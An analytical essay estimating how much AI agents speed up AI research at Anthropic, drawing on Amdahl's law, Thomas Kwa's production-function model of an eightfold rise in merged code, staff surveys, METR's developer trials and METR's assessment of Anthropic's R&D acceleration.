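Suppose a project takes 100 hours, 60 of them engineering. If agents make the engineering ten times as fast, that part takes 6 hours. The rest still takes 40, so the whole project takes 46 hours and is about 2.2 times as fast. Even if the engineering took no time at all, the project would still take 40 hours, so the maximum speedup is 2.5 times.

| Engineering's share of the hours | Engineering twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
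|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.25 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |

Once agents are fast, making them faster adds little. In the 60% row, going from ten times as fast to instant increases the overall speedup by only 15%, while raising engineering's share from 60% to 80% increases it by about 65%. The lack of a proper count of how researchers spend their hours is therefore a serious gap. Checking the agents' work also reduces the speedup. If people spend ten hours on it, the project takes 56 hours and the speedup falls from 2.2 times to 1.8.

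The law assumes that the team does the same work as before, only faster. But when code is faster to write, researchers also do work they would otherwise have skipped, such as running another ablation or building a tool to look at their data properly. Some of this work is valuable, so the true limit could be higher than the one in the table.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In July 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out what this implies for researcher uplift, the factor by which AI raises a researcher's effective output. An uplift of 3, as Kwa defines it, is as useful as having every researcher do everything three times as fast, including thinking. That is better than having three times as many researchers, who would get in each other's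 way.

Kwa used a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula in economics for output that needs more than one input:

research output = (code)^β × (everything else)^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half, roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable, and assumes that AI helps only with code. Eight times as much code then multiplies research output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

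If coding takes half of researchers' hours, Amdahl's law would limit the overall speedup to 2x. Kwa's figure is higher because the formula accounts for researchers changing what they do as coding gets faster. Someone who would have tested an idea with one experiment can now test it with five, and the formula assumes that the extra code keeps adding value, though at a diminishing rate.

The uplift depends heavily on the assumption that coding takes half the time. If it took a third, the uplift would be the cube root of 8, or 2, and if it took two-thirds, the uplift would be 4. Kwa says he is very uncertain about this share but keeps it fixed throughout. It is probably the weakest number in the model, because it can double depending on whether someone classifies the work by what is on the screen or by its purpose.

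### Why substitution hardly changes the answer

Cobb-Douglas also builds in an assumption about how well extra code makes up for a shortage of other work. Kwa relaxed it with a more general formula that has a parameter σ, the elasticity of substitution. When σ is 0, code and other work are useful only in fixed proportions. When σ is large, one can easily replace the other, and σ = 1 gives Cobb-Douglas. If g is the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding, U the researcher uplift and M the increase in code output, then

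U = [β·g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Nobody outside Anthropic knows g, but M is 8. For each value of σ, Kwa could therefore solve for the speed-up in coding and the uplift that goes with it:

| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
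| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

Researchers who produce eight times as much code end up a little under three times as productive, whether code is a good or a poor substitute for their other work, because two effects cancel. If code is a poor substitute, researchers would want only a little more of it, so an eightfold increase means coding must have become extremely fast. That frees nearly all their coding time for the rest of the job. If code is a good substitute, they would move most of their hours into coding, so output could rise eightfold with a much smaller speed-up per hour.

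The cancellation is almost exact only because 8 is close to e², or 7.39. If code output had risen 30-fold, the same equations would give an uplift of about 3.5 for σ = 0.5 and 8.5 for σ = 2. As agents write more code, this method will therefore estimate uplift less precisely unless somebody also measures how researchers divide their time.

Kwa also uses the eightfold rise to rule out the view that other work strictly limits research. Suppose code and other work were useful only in fixed proportions. Even if writing code took no time, researchers could at most double their other work, so they would have no reason to write more than twice as much code. This inference assumes that people write code only when it is the best use of their time. Someone convinced that judgment is the bottleneck can accept the same data and conclude that much of the new code adds very little to research.

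### Longer code and less useful code

The calculation treats all code as equally valuable and equally easy to speed up. Kwa dropped the second assumption by dividing code into low-stakes and high-stakes work, with AI speeding up the high-stakes part much less. One version assumes that researchers used to split their coding time evenly between the two. In that version, low-stakes code now goes about 23 times as fast and high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast, which gives an uplift of about 2.5. Across the splits Kwa finds plausible, the uplift is between 2.3 and 2.7.

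AI may also write more lines of code to do the same thing. The best evidence for this is slight and comes from METR's early 2025 trial with open-source developers, in which ten people did some tasks with AI and some without. Their changes were between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long with AI. Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough central figure, which reduces the eightfold increase to about 4.4-fold and the uplift to between 1.8 and 2.1.

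Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than a factor of two, because much of the increase came after the last quarter of 2025. AI already wrote most of the code by then, and code output per person was 2.5 times the old level. It later rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times. If newer models are not much wordier than those of late 2025, most of that later rise is real. But Kwa's evidence on the newer models is anecdotal, and he points out that researchers who no longer have time to read the code may let it get longer.

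Concise code can also have little value. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used agents to build a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. If such code takes a twentieth of the usual time to write, it need only be a twentieth as valuable to be worth writing. Yet each line of it adds as much to a line count as a line of code for an important experiment.

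Nate Rush, a METR colleague who commented on Kwa's draft, thinks these problems are enough to defeat the argument. If AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of the code has very little value, the eightfold increase shrinks to roughly 2.5-fold, and the square root of 2.5 is only 1.6. Rush also worries that the average may include people who do no research, because Anthropic counts anyone who contributed code in the past twelve months. Rush agrees that an uplift of 2 for a single researcher is plausible, but doesn't think one metric justifies so much confidence in it. Kwa's own estimate, after all the adjustments, is about 2.5 and probably over 2.

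I think Rush has the stronger argument about the code count. Kwa's mathematics deals thoroughly with substitution, which turns out to matter little. The time spent coding before AI and the value of the new code matter most, and both are guesses. Anthropic could check them by, for example, taking a random sample of merged changes, asking researchers which ones they would have written by hand, and seeing which ones anybody was still using a month later.

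### Limited computing power

Researchers who produce more experiments still need GPUs to run them. To allow for this, Kwa borrows a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

speed-up of research = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

If computing power stays the same, an uplift of 2.83 speeds up research by 2.83^0.55, or about 1.8 times. Doubling the pace of research would take an uplift of 3.5. Applying the same formula to the other estimates gives:

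| Assumption about the extra code | Researcher uplift | Speed-up of research as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| As valuable as the old code | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| AI speeds up low-stakes code more | 2.3–2.7 | 1.6–1.7 |
| The same, and AI code is 1.83 times as long | 1.8–2.1 | 1.4–1.5 |
| Only 2.5 times as much useful code | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The exponents are estimates too, and the formula is optimistic in treating more labour as always helping a bit, however scarce GPUs are. That is reasonable for modest gains, because a faster team can waste less of its computing power, but less so for very large gains, because the team eventually has no more waste to remove.

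This step also reconciles Kwa's estimate with Anthropic's. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said the acceleration was "well short of" a sustained doubling of its overall progress and was concentrated in engineering. A researcher uplift of 2 to 3 would fit that statement.

### What staff report

Anthropic surveyed 130 of its staff in March 2026, and their median estimate was that AI had raised their output fourfold. In Greenblatt's formula, a real fourfold increase would make research about 2.1 times as fast. That is hard to reconcile with a speedup "well short of" a doubling a month later, unless staff were overestimating or computing power limits research more than the formula allows.

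METR has little confidence in surveys of this kind. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used an earlier staff survey to argue that its models could not automate research. In a review of the report, METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR concluded that the results were weak evidence about the level of risk. These criticisms don't show whether the true uplift was higher or lower, and they apply equally to surveys quoted as evidence that AI is transforming research.

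METR's own survey has some of the same weaknesses. Kwa says the engineers and researchers who answered it reported an average uplift of around twofold. Their jobs vary widely, so the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, but it suggests that fourfold is not typical of technical work.

### METR's trials with developers

METR (2025) ran a trial that randomly assigned experienced open-source developers to do each task with or without AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster.

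The slowdown is out of date because it involved models from early 2025, but the developers' misjudgment is still relevant. They overestimated the effect of AI by a factor of roughly 1.4. If Anthropic's staff overestimated it by the same factor, their fourfold uplift would really be 2.8, which is Kwa's figure. The match is a coincidence and shouldn't persuade anyone. Kwa notes that some of the developers' error came from inexperience with AI, whereas Anthropic's staff have plenty of experience.

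METR tried to repeat the trial with newer models but could no longer interpret the result. Some developers expected so much from AI that they would not take part if they might have to work without it. Others held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. The trial therefore missed some of the people and tasks with the largest gains, and METR (2026) thinks its estimate was probably too low. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour may have made the problem worse. METR thinks this selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, but the missing developers probably include the most active users of AI, who are most like the staff of an AI company.

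A newer design avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. All had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

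The 1.8 times speedup is the gain from one model to another, so the gain over working without AI could be much larger. The participants were optimizing a script that they could time, which is about as checkable as research work gets. The result is good evidence that better agents speed up such work even for people who already have a capable one, but it doesn't show that the participants would be 1.8 times as fast at deciding what to train.

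### METR's assessment of Anthropic

None of these measures shows whether the models are improving faster. The best evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3x or 3x.

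The public part of the case depends mainly on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Details appear in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR compared how quickly the score rose before and after October 2025:

| Analysis | Rate since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval of the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
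| Range across other reasonable ways to do the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

If the speedup was 1.9 times, Anthropic made almost two years of progress at the old rate in one year. But the low end of the range is barely an acceleration, and the result relies on models that outsiders can't test. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. That is much harder to argue when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

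METR had stronger evidence than this but could not publish it. Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is believable, but without the evidence, readers have to trust METR's judgment on the central question. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

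One reason to trust METR here is that it took no payment from Anthropic. Another is that its conclusion was less comfortable for the company than the one Anthropic had published. In its public report in August, Anthropic said AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that in the private version of that report, Anthropic put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

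The result surprised people who follow this closely. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model from less than three months earlier gave under a 4% chance to an acceleration as large as the one they think METR's report implies.

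### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed to the change in late 2025. Lifland and colleagues infer from this that AI has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which matches 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 is 1.74).

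Kwa's 1.8 is the speed-up of research, while METR's similar figure is the speed-up of the models' improvement, which also comes from larger training runs. Suppose research and training compute normally contribute equally. If research goes 1.8 times as fast and training compute grows at its usual rate, overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast. METR's central estimate is therefore higher than Kwa's model would have predicted from the code data, though agents also improved between July and October.

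Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, made the calculation in the other direction in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). If overall progress doubles while training compute grows no faster than before, research must speed up by more than a factor of two, or by a factor of three if research and training compute had been contributing equally. Cotra then assumes that labour and computing power for experiments are about equally important to research, so the uplift to labour must be roughly the square of the speed-up. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it, she gets an uplift of 4 to 9, which she raises to perhaps 10 because faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, which is fairly close, but the history of such reports is a reason not to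 rely on the agreement.

The squaring is correct only if computing power for experiments grew no faster than usual. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it probably did grow faster, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more GPUs. If labour and computing power for experiments both triple, research goes three times as fast, so the uplift needed is 3 instead of 9. By Greenblatt's formula, AI's share of the acceleration would then be 55% of METR's 80% estimate, or 44%.

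METR's statement about training compute doesn't settle this, because the GPUs in question run experiments, not the final training run. But Tadepalli's argument also depends on Anthropic having obtained those GPUs. Extra computing power has to come from new purchases or from other uses, such as serving customers, and it gets more expensive as a company needs more of it. If Anthropic bought GPUs because AI had given its researchers more experiments worth running, both the GPUs and AI were necessary for the acceleration.

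Tom Davidson, a researcher who works on forecasts of AI progress, reads the result as evidence against strong claims that computing power limits research. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he argues that more labour has already made progress about twice as fast without the company running into such a limit. He adds that computing power could still become the constraint later, and that many algorithms may show their value only in larger training runs. His main point assumes that computing power kept growing at the same rate, which Tadepalli disputes for experiments.

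Anthropic could resolve much of this by publishing how its computing power for experiments has grown. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they allocate computing power and how much research AI performs. A yearly figure that separated experiments from final training runs would be more useful here than another staff survey.

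### What the acceleration says about the argument

This evidence supports the modest conclusion that AI speeds up research while people still direct it. Anthropic's progress probably accelerated, and even on Tadepalli's account AI was a large part of the reason. That weakens the case that limits on computing power or human judgment would keep coding agents from making a noticeable difference.

It is harder to show that automating engineering caused the acceleration. METR gives no figures for separate stages of model development, so agents may have helped mainly by writing code or in another way, such as producing training tasks. Part of the acceleration may also have had little to do with labour. Davidson points out that reinforcement learning made some progress easier, and the index consists largely of well-specified tasks, where reinforcement learning helps most. A company can get faster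 at raising scores on such tasks without getting faster at improving every ability it wants in a model, and results on METR's tests of judgment were much weaker.

The evidence for the strong conclusion is weaker. METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic says Claude matches or outperforms skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but still has large gaps in choosing goals.

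These findings are compatible with a doubling of the pace, because an agent can be very useful to a researcher and still be poor at research alone. In a hypothetical project of ten tasks, each task takes a researcher four hours by hand, and an agent gets each one right 75% of the time. The researcher spends half an hour on each task instructing the agent and checking its work, and does the task by hand if the agent fails. Each task then takes an hour and a half on average, so the project goes 2.7 times as fast. Working alone, the same agent would get all ten tasks right only about 6% of the time.

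This works only if checking is quick. If the researcher needed two and a half hours to instruct the agent and find out whether it was right, each task would take three and a half hours on average, and nearly all of the gain would disappear. Experiments that run without error but give misleading results are slow to check in this way, which is one reason a speed-up on checkable work may not extend to the rest of research.

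The same example suggests that a measured speed-up gives little warning of when agents could work without people. If the agent's success rate rose from 75% to 95%, the researcher's speed-up would roughly double, from 2.7 times to 5.7 times, while the agent's chance of finishing the whole project alone would rise tenfold, from 6% to 60%.
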